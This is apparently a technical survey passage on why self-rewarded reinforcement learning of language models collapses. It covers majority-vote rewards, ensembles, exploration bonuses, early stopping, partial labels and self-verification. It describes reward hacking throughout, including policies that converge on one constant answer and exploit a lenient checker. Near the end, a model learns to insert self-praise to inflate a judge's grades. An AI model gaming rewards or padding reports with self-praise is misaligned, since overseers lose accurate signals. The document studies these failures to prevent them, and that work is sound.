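Suppose the model answers the original version with 12 five times and 15 three times, and the rewritten version with 15 six times and 12 twice. Each version is labelled with the other's most common answer, so the label is 15 for the original and 12 for the rewritten version. Under GRPO, the update from the original pushes towards 15 with a strength of about 0.48, and the update from the rewritten version pushes towards 12 with a strength of about 0.43. If the model handles the two versions similarly, the updates nearly cancel. Disagreement between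 the versions therefore removes most of a doubtful training signal, but it does not establish which answer is right.

If the two versions share a majority answer, training reinforces it as usual. A policy that answers 1 to everything gives the same answer to both versions and earns the full reward, so the method does not rule out the worst kind of collapse.

Co-rewarding-I remained stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO-14k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH questions may be easier to reword in varied ways. Another possible cause is DAPO-14k's greater size and difficulty, which also make collapse more likely under an ordinary majority reward.

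Rewriting also doubles the number of questions, so Zhang and colleagues ran a version that used both the original and rewritten questions but took an ordinary vote on each. With Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH, Co-rewarding-I scored 81.2% on MATH-500 and this version scored 80.2%. With Llama, the scores were 50.2% and 48.0%. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so exchanging the labels may have added little to accuracy.

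Kong and colleagues get a different kind of second view from round-trip training. The model describes a molecule, and its reward depends on a frozen copy of the model recovering the molecule from that description. Giving every molecule the same description would therefore score poorly. Copying the molecule into the description would score well, so they also reward the correct format, with enough weight that a response in the wrong format can never outscore one in the right format. The next phase trains in the opposite direction, from descriptions to molecules.

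This protection against constant answers works only on tasks where the model can recover the input from the output. A final answer such as 15, for example, does not contain enough information to recover the mathematics problem.

### Pooling the votes of several policies

A policy that votes on its own answers cannot notice a mistake it makes consistently. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) proposes RLER, which takes rewards from an ensemble of $K$ policies. If policy $k$ gives answer $a$ in a share $p^{(k)}_a$ of its rollouts, the ensemble's label is the answer with the highest average share:

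$$\bar p_a=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_a^{(k)}$$

Suppose the first of three policies gives the wrong answer, 12, in 60% of its rollouts and the correct answer, 15, in 30%. The other two policies each give 12 in 30% of their rollouts and 15 in 50%. The average share is 40% for 12 and about 43% for 15, so the ensemble picks 15, whereas the first policy alone would pick 12.

The method aims for accuracy, unbiasedness and robustness. Averaging should lower reward noise, the measure of accuracy, because it dilutes errors peculiar to one policy, but it does not remove errors that the policies share. Policies trained from the same starting model probably share many errors, and they may become more alike if they all train on the ensemble's labels. The problem is worse in M-GRPO because its second voter is an average of the policy's earlier versions.

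RLER can correct a majority answer only if some policies prefer a different one, and generating rollouts from every policy adds to the cost.

### Starting with easier problems

SRT avoided reward hacking for three passes over the easiest third of DAPO, as reported above. At 16 problems per step, three passes over about 5,800 problems take roughly 1,090 steps, about the same as one pass over the full set. Accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 when training on the full set, so the easier run was long enough for a similar decline to appear.

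In Ding's theory, selecting problems by the size of the majority is safer because it removes many of the undecided problems that drive a shared shift. But it also admits problems on which the model is consistently wrong, and it limits how much the model can learn by leaving out the hard problems it most needs.

SeRL kept only problems on which 20% to 80% of rollouts agreed, which excluded some of the problems that SRT's selection would favour. Both methods reject problems on which very few rollouts agree, and this may be what matters for stability.

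### Three outcomes of adding exploration

Agreement and majority rewards favor common answers. Exploration counteracts this and keeps the policy spread over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong exploration must be to prevent collapse on a single problem with $n$ possible answers. They also count becoming certain of a correct answer as collapse.

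They start with the agreement reward and a pull towards equal probabilities. With exploration strength $c$, the score of answer $a$ changes at the rate

$$p_a\Big(p_a-\sum_b p_b^2\Big)+c\Big(\frac1n-p_a\Big)$$

The first term comes from the reward, and the second, the exploration term, pulls the probability towards $1/n$. Suppose all answers are equally likely and one gains a small lead $\delta$. The reward term is then about $\delta/n$ and the exploration term is $-c\delta$. The lead grows if $c$ is below $1/n$ and shrinks if it is above.

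An answer that already leads by a lot is harder to bring down. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M=0.5$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. With exploration stronger than this, no leading answer can keep its lead.

For ten possible answers, the two thresholds are 0.10 and 0.28. The table shows one value of $c$ in each range.

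| Exploration strength | Outcome with ten possible answers |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | One answer ends with a probability of 0.95, from almost any start |
| 0.20 | A leading answer that starts above 0.235 ends at 0.765, and one that starts below 0.235 falls to 0.10 |
| 0.30 | Every answer ends at 0.10 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on the answers' initial probabilities because the agreement reward for an answer equals its probability. At $c=0.20$, this reward can maintain a large lead but not a small one. Exploration that is strong enough to prevent a collapse may therefore be too weak to reverse one. The least exploration is needed at the beginning, before one answer has pulled ahead.

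The thresholds also depend on the reward. With 16 rollouts per group and ten possible answers, they are 0.088 and 0.243 for the agreement reward but 0.363 and 0.766 for the majority reward. The KL penalty in TTRL acts somewhat like exploration because it pulls the policy towards the starting model. Its strength is 0.001, less than 1/300 of the lower threshold for the majority reward. This comparison is rough because the penalty acts on tokens and does not pull towards equal probabilities.

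Hwang and Hwang also show that raising the sampling temperature changes how fast their model collapses but not whether it does, which fits He and colleagues' experiments.

### A bonus for rare answers

The number of possible answers is unknown for most mathematics problems, so there is no obvious set of equal probabilities to aim for. A bonus for rare answers avoids this difficulty. If $N_a$ of the $G$ rollouts in a group give answer $a$, each of them earns an extra

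$$-c_b\log\frac{N_a}{G}$$

where $c_b$ is the strength of the bonus. An answer that appears once in eight rollouts gets a bonus of $2.08\,c_b$, while one that appears seven times gets only $0.13\,c_b$.

The important case is a nearly collapsed policy, where all but one of the rollouts give the leading answer. Each majority rollout earns a reward of 1, and the odd one out earns 0. The odd one out has the larger bonus, by $c_b\log(G-1)$. It comes out ahead if this exceeds 1, that is, if

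$$c_b>\frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight, the threshold is 0.514.

The bonus must be stronger if it is added after GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation. In the same group, that standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the division increases the difference between the majority reward and zero from 1 to $G/\sqrt{G-1}$. For groups of eight, the difference becomes 3.02, and the bonus must be about three times as strong to overcome it.

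| Rollouts per group | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Bonus added after it, to keep a spread-out policy from collapsing | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Bonus added after it, to reverse a collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

With free-form answers, the bonus must be 2.3 to 2.7 times as strong to prevent a collapse if it enters after the division. With ten fixed answers, the factor is 2.8 to 3.2. If the bonus enters before the division, the same threshold applies to preventing and reversing a collapse.

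The same problem affects any exploration term left out of the division. For the majority reward with ten answers and 16 rollouts, dividing only the reward raises the thresholds for the pull towards equal probabilities from 0.363 and 0.766 to about 0.81 and 1.59. Dividing the exploration term as well, or not dividing at all, largely avoids this increase.

### Tests of the thresholds on language models

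Hwang and Hwang first tested the bonus on their 64 multiple-choice questions. They started from a spread-out policy, used groups of 8 to 64 rollouts, and applied the bonus either before or after the division. All 16 runs collapsed at 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none of the 16 collapsed at about 1.2 times the threshold.

The questions still influenced one another with the bonus. In seven of the eight settings that avoided collapse, all 64 questions had the same leading letter, although the policy gave that letter a lower probability. To address this, Ding proposes a bonus that rewards variety in the answer distribution averaged over all problems. The policy could then give one answer a high probability on each problem, as long as it was not the same answer on every problem.

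They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems for 200 steps, with groups of eight rollouts. They chose the problems so that the starting model's majority answer was wrong on half of them. A problem counted as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of 32 new samples. In the six runs without a bonus, 66% to 79% of problems collapsed, counting only those that did not start close to the 95% threshold and still received usable answers.

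With a bonus of 0.6 before the division, at most 2% collapsed in any of six runs. With the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed in five runs, because 0.6 was below the threshold needed there to prevent collapse. Tests of other values showed that the threshold was between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, consistent with the predicted 0.51 and 1.38.

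The accuracy results are less favourable. For the last row of the table, a separately trained reward model picked one of 32 answers to each problem.

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6 before the division | Bonus of 0.6 after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| Pass@32 | 81.6% | 56.1% | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| Majority answer correct | 53.7% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
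| Answer picked by the reward model correct | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% | 52.8% |

On these problems, the bonus prevented most of the drop in pass@32 that training otherwise caused, but also most of the gain in pass@1. Pass@32 was 15 points higher than after training without the bonus, and pass@1 was almost 12 points lower. Compared with the untrained model, training with the bonus improved only pass@1, by about 1 point.

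The collapse in this experiment was also milder than the one in the long SRT run. The model without a bonus converged on a separate answer for each problem, which raised its pass@1, rather than giving the same answer to every problem. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can prevent sharpening, but not that it can prevent the sudden loss of accuracy seen on large problem sets.

Too strong a bonus caused a new failure in which the model stopped producing final answers. This happened in one of three runs with a bonus of 0.8 applied before the division, where nearly every response ran to the limit of 3,072 tokens, and in one of three runs with a bonus of 1.8 applied after it. In the other two runs at 0.8, pass@1 averaged 24.3%, well below its starting value.

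### Why exploration cannot correct a wrong majority

Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities. Suppose the answer 12 starts with a higher probability than 15. For 15 to overtake it, the two probabilities would first have to become equal. At that moment, swapping the two answers would change nothing in the equations. Because the equations determine the path both forward and backward in time, the probabilities would then have to be equal at every other time too. But 12 started with a higher probability, so 15 can never overtake it.

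The proof covers the average behaviour of training on one problem. It applies to the pull towards equal probabilities and to the bonus for rare answers, with or without GRPO's division. It also applies to rules that slow or pause the updates on a problem based only on the vote counts. These changes can all keep the correct answer among the samples, but none can make it the leading answer.

Random sampling and updates from other problems can still change the order in a real run. In the MATH-500 experiment, 14.7% of wrong majorities became correct with the bonus, compared with 9.9% without it. With the bonus, 16.6% of correct majorities became wrong, compared with 14.7% without it. Six runs are too few to establish either difference.

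Reliably changing the leading answer requires a signal that depends on the answers' content, such as a verifier that rejects a consistent but wrong answer. Keeping rare answers available is useful because such a signal can still select them. The reward model in the table provided this signal, and it selected correct answers more often after training with the bonus (56.9%) than without it (52.6%).

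### How long the stable runs lasted

He et al. concluded that tuning the settings of unmodified rewards only delays collapse. The changes described here could therefore prevent collapse without contradicting that conclusion. But a stable run would show this only if it lasted at least as long as the tuned runs that eventually failed. The table counts a problem each time it appears in a batch, including repeats.

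| Method | Different problems | Steps | Problems seen, with repeats | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority reward with the most stable settings | about 17,000 | about 1,000 | about 64,000 | Collapsed |
| Co-rewarding-I | about 14,100 | up to about 300 | up to about 38,000 | Collapsed |
| Co-rewarding-II | about 14,100 | about 300 | about 38,000 | Stable |
| SRT on the easiest third of DAPO | about 5,800 | about 1,090 | about 17,000 | Stable |
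| Bonus of 0.6 before the division | 128 | 200 | 3,200 | Stable |

None of these stable runs trained on as many problems as the tuned majority-reward run had by the time it collapsed. The run with easier problems lasted slightly more steps, but each step used 16 problems instead of 64. The bonus runs are the least comparable because they used only 128 problems, and training on small sets often remains stable without any remedy.

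Co-rewarding-II has the strongest evidence on a large problem set, because models trained with an ordinary majority reward collapsed on the same data within the same number of steps. It clearly delays collapse, but 300 steps are too few to show whether it prevents it. In the simple model above, an average that updates as slowly as Co-rewarding-II's teacher does at the end of training can delay growth by thousands of steps.

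## How much outside information is needed to detect or prevent collapse?

If each problem has one correct answer, accuracy on the training rollouts cannot exceed the average majority reward, because the correct answer cannot be more common than the most common answer. An average reward of 0.4 therefore means that at most 40% of the answers are right. The reward sets no lower limit on accuracy, which can be anything from 0 to 100% even when the reward reaches 1.

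In the eight-rollout example, full agreement on 12 earns the maximum reward whether or not 12 is correct. The outputs are identical in both cases, so no measurement of them can tell the cases apart without outside information, such as some correct answers. Even knowing that unrelated problems seldom share an answer can help.

### Warning signs that need no labels

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends setting alarm thresholds before a run starts for signals such as entropy, the spread of rewards, KL divergence and gradient size. According to the guide, most failed runs show trouble in these signals 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. One sign is entropy per token falling from about 0.4 towards less than 0.05.

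That lead time may not apply to self-generated rewards, which rise during a collapse. In the long SRT run in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the reward and the KL divergence jumped just as accuracy began to fall. An alarm on either would have detected the collapse as it began, but not in advance.

| Signal | Failure it can reveal | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden rise in reward | A switch to one answer for every problem | Slow sharpening towards wrong answers |
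| Jump in KL divergence | A large change in how the model writes | A change of answer with little change in wording |
| Falling entropy | Repetitive text | Random text before a fixed answer |
| Change in response length | Very short or padded responses | Wrong answers of ordinary length |
| Same answer across prompts | The answer 1 to every problem | A different wrong answer to each problem |

Entropy can fall or rise. He et al. found that a majority reward lowered it faster than an answer key did, while accuracy was still improving. After the SRT collapse, the words before the final answer were almost random, so their entropy was very high, and an alarm for low entropy alone would have missed the collapse.

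KL divergence can be too small to notice even when a model collapses onto a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its responses, and training raises this to 100% without changing how it reasons towards that answer. The divergence over a whole response is then $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51. Averaged over 500 tokens, as in the SRT measurements, it is about 0.001 per token.

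The same signals also produce false alarms. During SRT training on the easiest third of DAPO, the reward quickly approached 1 and settled around 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from, yet accuracy did not fall. The KL divergence stayed far below its level in the collapsed run, so reward and KL divergence together were more informative than reward alone. Shorter responses can also be harmless. TTRL shortened one model's responses to easy problems by almost three quarters while accuracy rose.

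Comparing final answers across prompts is the most direct test for the collapse seen in SRT, and it takes almost no extra computation because the vote already extracts those answers. If Ding's account of a shared push is right, the fraction of problems with the same leading answer should begin to grow before the reward jumps. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a quarter of the answers should match by chance, so the answer frequencies before training are a sensible baseline.

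### Early stopping

A small set of labelled problems can reveal what these signals miss. The SRT researchers held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, as a labelled validation set and used it to choose when to stop training. Accuracy on the test sets peaked at about the same step, and the chosen checkpoint was close to the best on all of them.

Accuracy measured on 174 problems has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points when accuracy is near 40% and the model answers each problem once. This is precise enough to detect a collapse, but not to rank two checkpoints near the peak. Sampling more responses per problem would reduce part of this error.

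All the test sets contained competition mathematics, so their shared peak is only weak evidence that a mathematics validation set would protect other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a related problem in which reward hacking occasionally persisted on unlabelled data while the labelled data still gave reasonable signals. The validation problems should therefore resemble the unlabelled ones.

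The accuracy of majority-vote answers on training problems may give an earlier warning of collapse than accuracy on a test set. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance dropped sharply. Measuring this requires labels for some of the training problems.

Early stopping preserves peak performance but cannot raise it. On DAPO, SRT's peak was well below what training with true answers achieved. Raising the peak requires outside information in the training itself.

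### Why a few labels may not stabilise training

The simplest approach is to use the answer key where labels exist and a majority reward everywhere else. Suppose 20% of the problems have labels and 2% of the correct answers are 1. A policy that always answers 1 earns the full reward on the unlabelled problems and almost nothing on the others:

$$0.8\times1+0.2\times0.02=0.804$$

A policy that solves 40% of the problems, with 60% of its rollouts agreeing on average, earns only

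$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.4=0.56$$

The constant answer still receives more reward. In this example, labels would have to cover about 51% of the problems before the more accurate policy matched it. Training may not find the policy with the highest reward, but labeling a small share of the problems does not remove the incentive to collapse.

Wang and colleagues tested such a mixture on DAPO. They trained three Qwen3 base models for two passes, with correct answers for 20% of the problems, or roughly 3,400 labels per pass. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They say they aim to maximise the best checkpoint's performance, so these scores do not show how the runs ended.

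| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority reward, no labels | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Labels chosen by CARE, 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| Labels for every problem | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random 20% of the problems brought no clear benefit, and most runs that mixed labelled and unlabelled problems still collapsed. Training on the labelled problems alone worked better.

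### Choosing which problems to label and which to discard

CARE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, spends labels where a wrong vote would mislead the model most. They measure this as the distance between the GRPO advantages that the vote produces and those that the correct answer would produce:

$$s=\lVert A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{vote}}\rVert_2$$

If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and three give the correct answer, 15, every advantage has the wrong sign and $s$ is 5.66, the largest possible value for eight rollouts. If the other three answers are also wrong, the true advantages are all zero and $s$ is 2.83. A label stops training from reinforcing 12 in both cases, but it is more useful when the model sometimes solves the problem, because it also identifies correct responses to reinforce.

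The distance depends on the correct answer, so CARE must estimate it before requesting a label. Two small classifiers make this estimate from the model's internal activations, the response lengths and the distribution of answers. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts how misleading a wrong vote would be. CARE keeps the votes that look reliable, requests labels for those predicted to be most misleading and discards the remaining problems. The new labels are also used to train the classifiers.

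Much of CARE's gain probably comes from discarding problems. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that used the true distances to choose which problems to label, but kept the majority reward on all the others. Even with this perfect information, it did worse than CARE on every model. For the 4B model, CARE worked best when it trusted the votes on only 25% of the problems. Another 20% were labelled, so it discarded more than half of the data.

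Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *TraPO* with a different method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Labelled problems | Unlabelled problems | Reward on the unlabelled problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority | 38.2% |
| 0 | 45,000 | Self-certainty | 38.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | None | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Majority | 39.2% |
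| 1,000 | 3,000 | Self-certainty | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Majority, filtered by TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 | 0 | None | 43.1% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | Majority, filtered by TraPO | 45.6% |
| 45,000 | 0 | None | 45.5% |

One thousand labelled problems helped slightly more than 45,000 unlabelled ones. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems without filtering changed accuracy by less than a point, whereas filtering them added about 3 points.

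TraPO first updates the model on labelled problems only. After each pass, it records how often rollouts for each labelled problem match the correct answer, and how often rollouts for each unlabelled problem match the majority answer. It then adds to training the unlabelled problems whose records resemble the average record of the labelled problems. If the labelled average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, an unlabelled problem whose agreement rises from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 has a cosine similarity of 0.997 to that average. A problem whose agreement falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.81.

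Agreement on a wrong answer can rise along the same path, so this filter cannot exclude every error. The initial phase helps because any growth in agreement during it comes from learning on correct answers. Yang and colleagues report that similarity correlates strongly with true performance on the unlabelled problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

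TraPO with 4,000 labels has practically the same average score as training with 45,000 labels, which is a large saving in labels. The paper states that TraPO wins on every benchmark, but in its own results TraPO was behind on AIME 2024 (24.3% against 25.1%) and AMC (60.0% against 62.0%).

### A verifier trained on 200 labels

Labels can also train a separate model to recognise correct solutions. In *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and 200 labelled mathematics problems. The model attempted the problems, and a copy of it learned to predict whether each solution was right. This verifier then evaluated solutions to 100,000 unlabelled problems. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on the 2,911 solutions that the verifier accepted with the least uncertainty.

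| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and all 100,000 generated solutions | 25.6% |
| 200 labelled problems and every solution the verifier accepted | 27.4% |
| 200 labelled problems and the 2,911 most certain acceptances | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6% |

The selected solutions helped about as much as 2,800 additional labels. But the test set had only 500 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Kato and colleagues also used 500 labelled validation problems to decide when to stop training, so they actually needed 700 labels.

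This was one round of supervised fine-tuning, and the verifier judged the solutions before the model was trained on them. In reinforcement learning, the policy would keep adapting to the verifier's scores. A frozen verifier would then be subject to the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in reward models, and 200 labels might not be enough to keep it accurate on the policy's later responses.

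### Self-verification on Countdown

Some tasks need no answer key because checking an answer is much easier than finding a correct one. In Countdown, a model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. For example, if the numbers are 4, 6 and 9 and the target is 30, one solution is $4\times9-6$. There are up to 192 ways to order, combine and bracket three numbers with the four basic operations, but checking a proposed expression takes one calculation.

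He and colleagues used 4,000 Countdown problems to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base. Two different procedures scored the expressions:

- The model itself received a checking prompt with the numbers, the target and its expression, and answered True or False. This answer supplied the training reward.
- A fixed program calculated whether the expression was correct. Its result supplied the true reward for monitoring, and the training reward in a separate comparison run.

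The paper plots the model's own verdict as the reward used during training. That verdict was sometimes wrong, so the fixed program cannot have supplied the reward, although one ambiguous passage about the scoring could suggest that the program rewarded every run.

He and colleagues attribute a dip in reward accuracy around step 200 to the policy trying to exploit the checker. Accuracy then recovered and stabilised above 0.5, while the true reward kept rising. Both models also reached higher validation accuracy than they did with a log-probability reward.

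A reward accuracy just above 0.5 sounds little better than guessing, but the figure is hard to interpret alone. Let $a$ be the share of expressions that are correct, $t$ the chance that the checker accepts a correct one and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{reward accuracy}=a\,t+(1-a)(1-f)$$

whereas the average advantage of a correct expression over a wrong one is $t-f$. Suppose 20% of the expressions are correct. A checker that always answers False has a reward accuracy of 0.80 and teaches the model nothing. One that accepts 90% of correct expressions and 50% of wrong ones has a reward accuracy of only 0.58, but correct expressions earn 0.4 more on average. The steady rise in true reward suggests that the model's checks were useful in this sense.

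A policy can still exploit a checker that has an advantage on average. For example, if the checker always accepts expressions that use a number twice, the policy can learn to write those even though the checker rejects most other wrong expressions.

### Is self-verification an outside check?

He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, which they define as independent of the model's internal state. That label fits a verdict from the fixed program, but not one from the model being trained. Under the definitions used here, the model's verdict is a judge reward on a task with unusually clear rules.

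Unlike a majority vote, a check can reject a wrong expression even when it appears in every rollout, because the check examines the answer's content rather than how often the answer occurs. An accurate check would also reject that expression on problems with different numbers. The remaining danger is a checker that accepts everything, which would give the policy the full reward however poor its expressions were.

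The checking prompt also contains outside information because people wrote its rules, including that every number must appear exactly once. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned successfully with only one of two prompts, the one that told it to reject missing or invalid expressions immediately and not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version succeeded with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

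*RLSR* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, using the model's own verdicts as rewards and testing four different judging prompts. With weaker prompts, the self-assigned reward rose away from the true reward and performance suffered. The researchers revised the prompt repeatedly to reduce false acceptances, and they used a formal verifier to measure the checker's errors. The resulting run needed no answer key for its rewards, although the verifier had already helped the researchers design it.

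*Trust, But Verify* (2025) uses the outside check during training as well. The model solves problems with known answers and learns to verify its own solutions, while a fixed rule checks whether each verdict is right. If the model becomes more lenient, it loses reward whenever it accepts a wrong solution.

### What fixed checks leave unchecked

As He and colleagues point out, a compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves. The policy cannot raise its reward by changing a compiler or a proof checker, but it can still exploit anything their rules do not cover.

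Tests cover only some inputs, so an incorrect program can pass them. If a function should recognise even numbers and the tests use only 2, 4 and 10, a program that always returns True passes. Testing an odd number would catch this error, but passing a finite set of tests does not generally prove that a program is correct.

A proof checker covers every case of the formal statement it receives, but it cannot check whether that statement means the same as the original question. If a problem asks for the smallest positive integer with some property and the translation leaves out "positive", a valid proof might establish 0 as the answer. Similarly, the data gate in proposer-solver training can reject programs with unstable outputs, but running Python does not show whether a question in ordinary language is clear.

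Open-ended writing has few properties that a fixed rule can check. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a mixed case, in which a language model was trained to predict how terminals, websites and other software respond to an agent's actions. A language-model judge graded each prediction on five criteria. The trained model learned to insert praise such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its grades without making the predictions more accurate.

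The researchers combined the judge's grades with executable checks in a ratio of nine to one. They also required exact matches for predictable content and hid the policy's reasoning from the judge. They report that training with the combined reward was stable, but they do not separate the effects of these measures on self-praise. The executable checks covered only the part of the data where a program could decide whether the prediction was right. For an essay, a program can check the length or whether a quotation appears in its source, but a person or model must still judge the strength of the argument.
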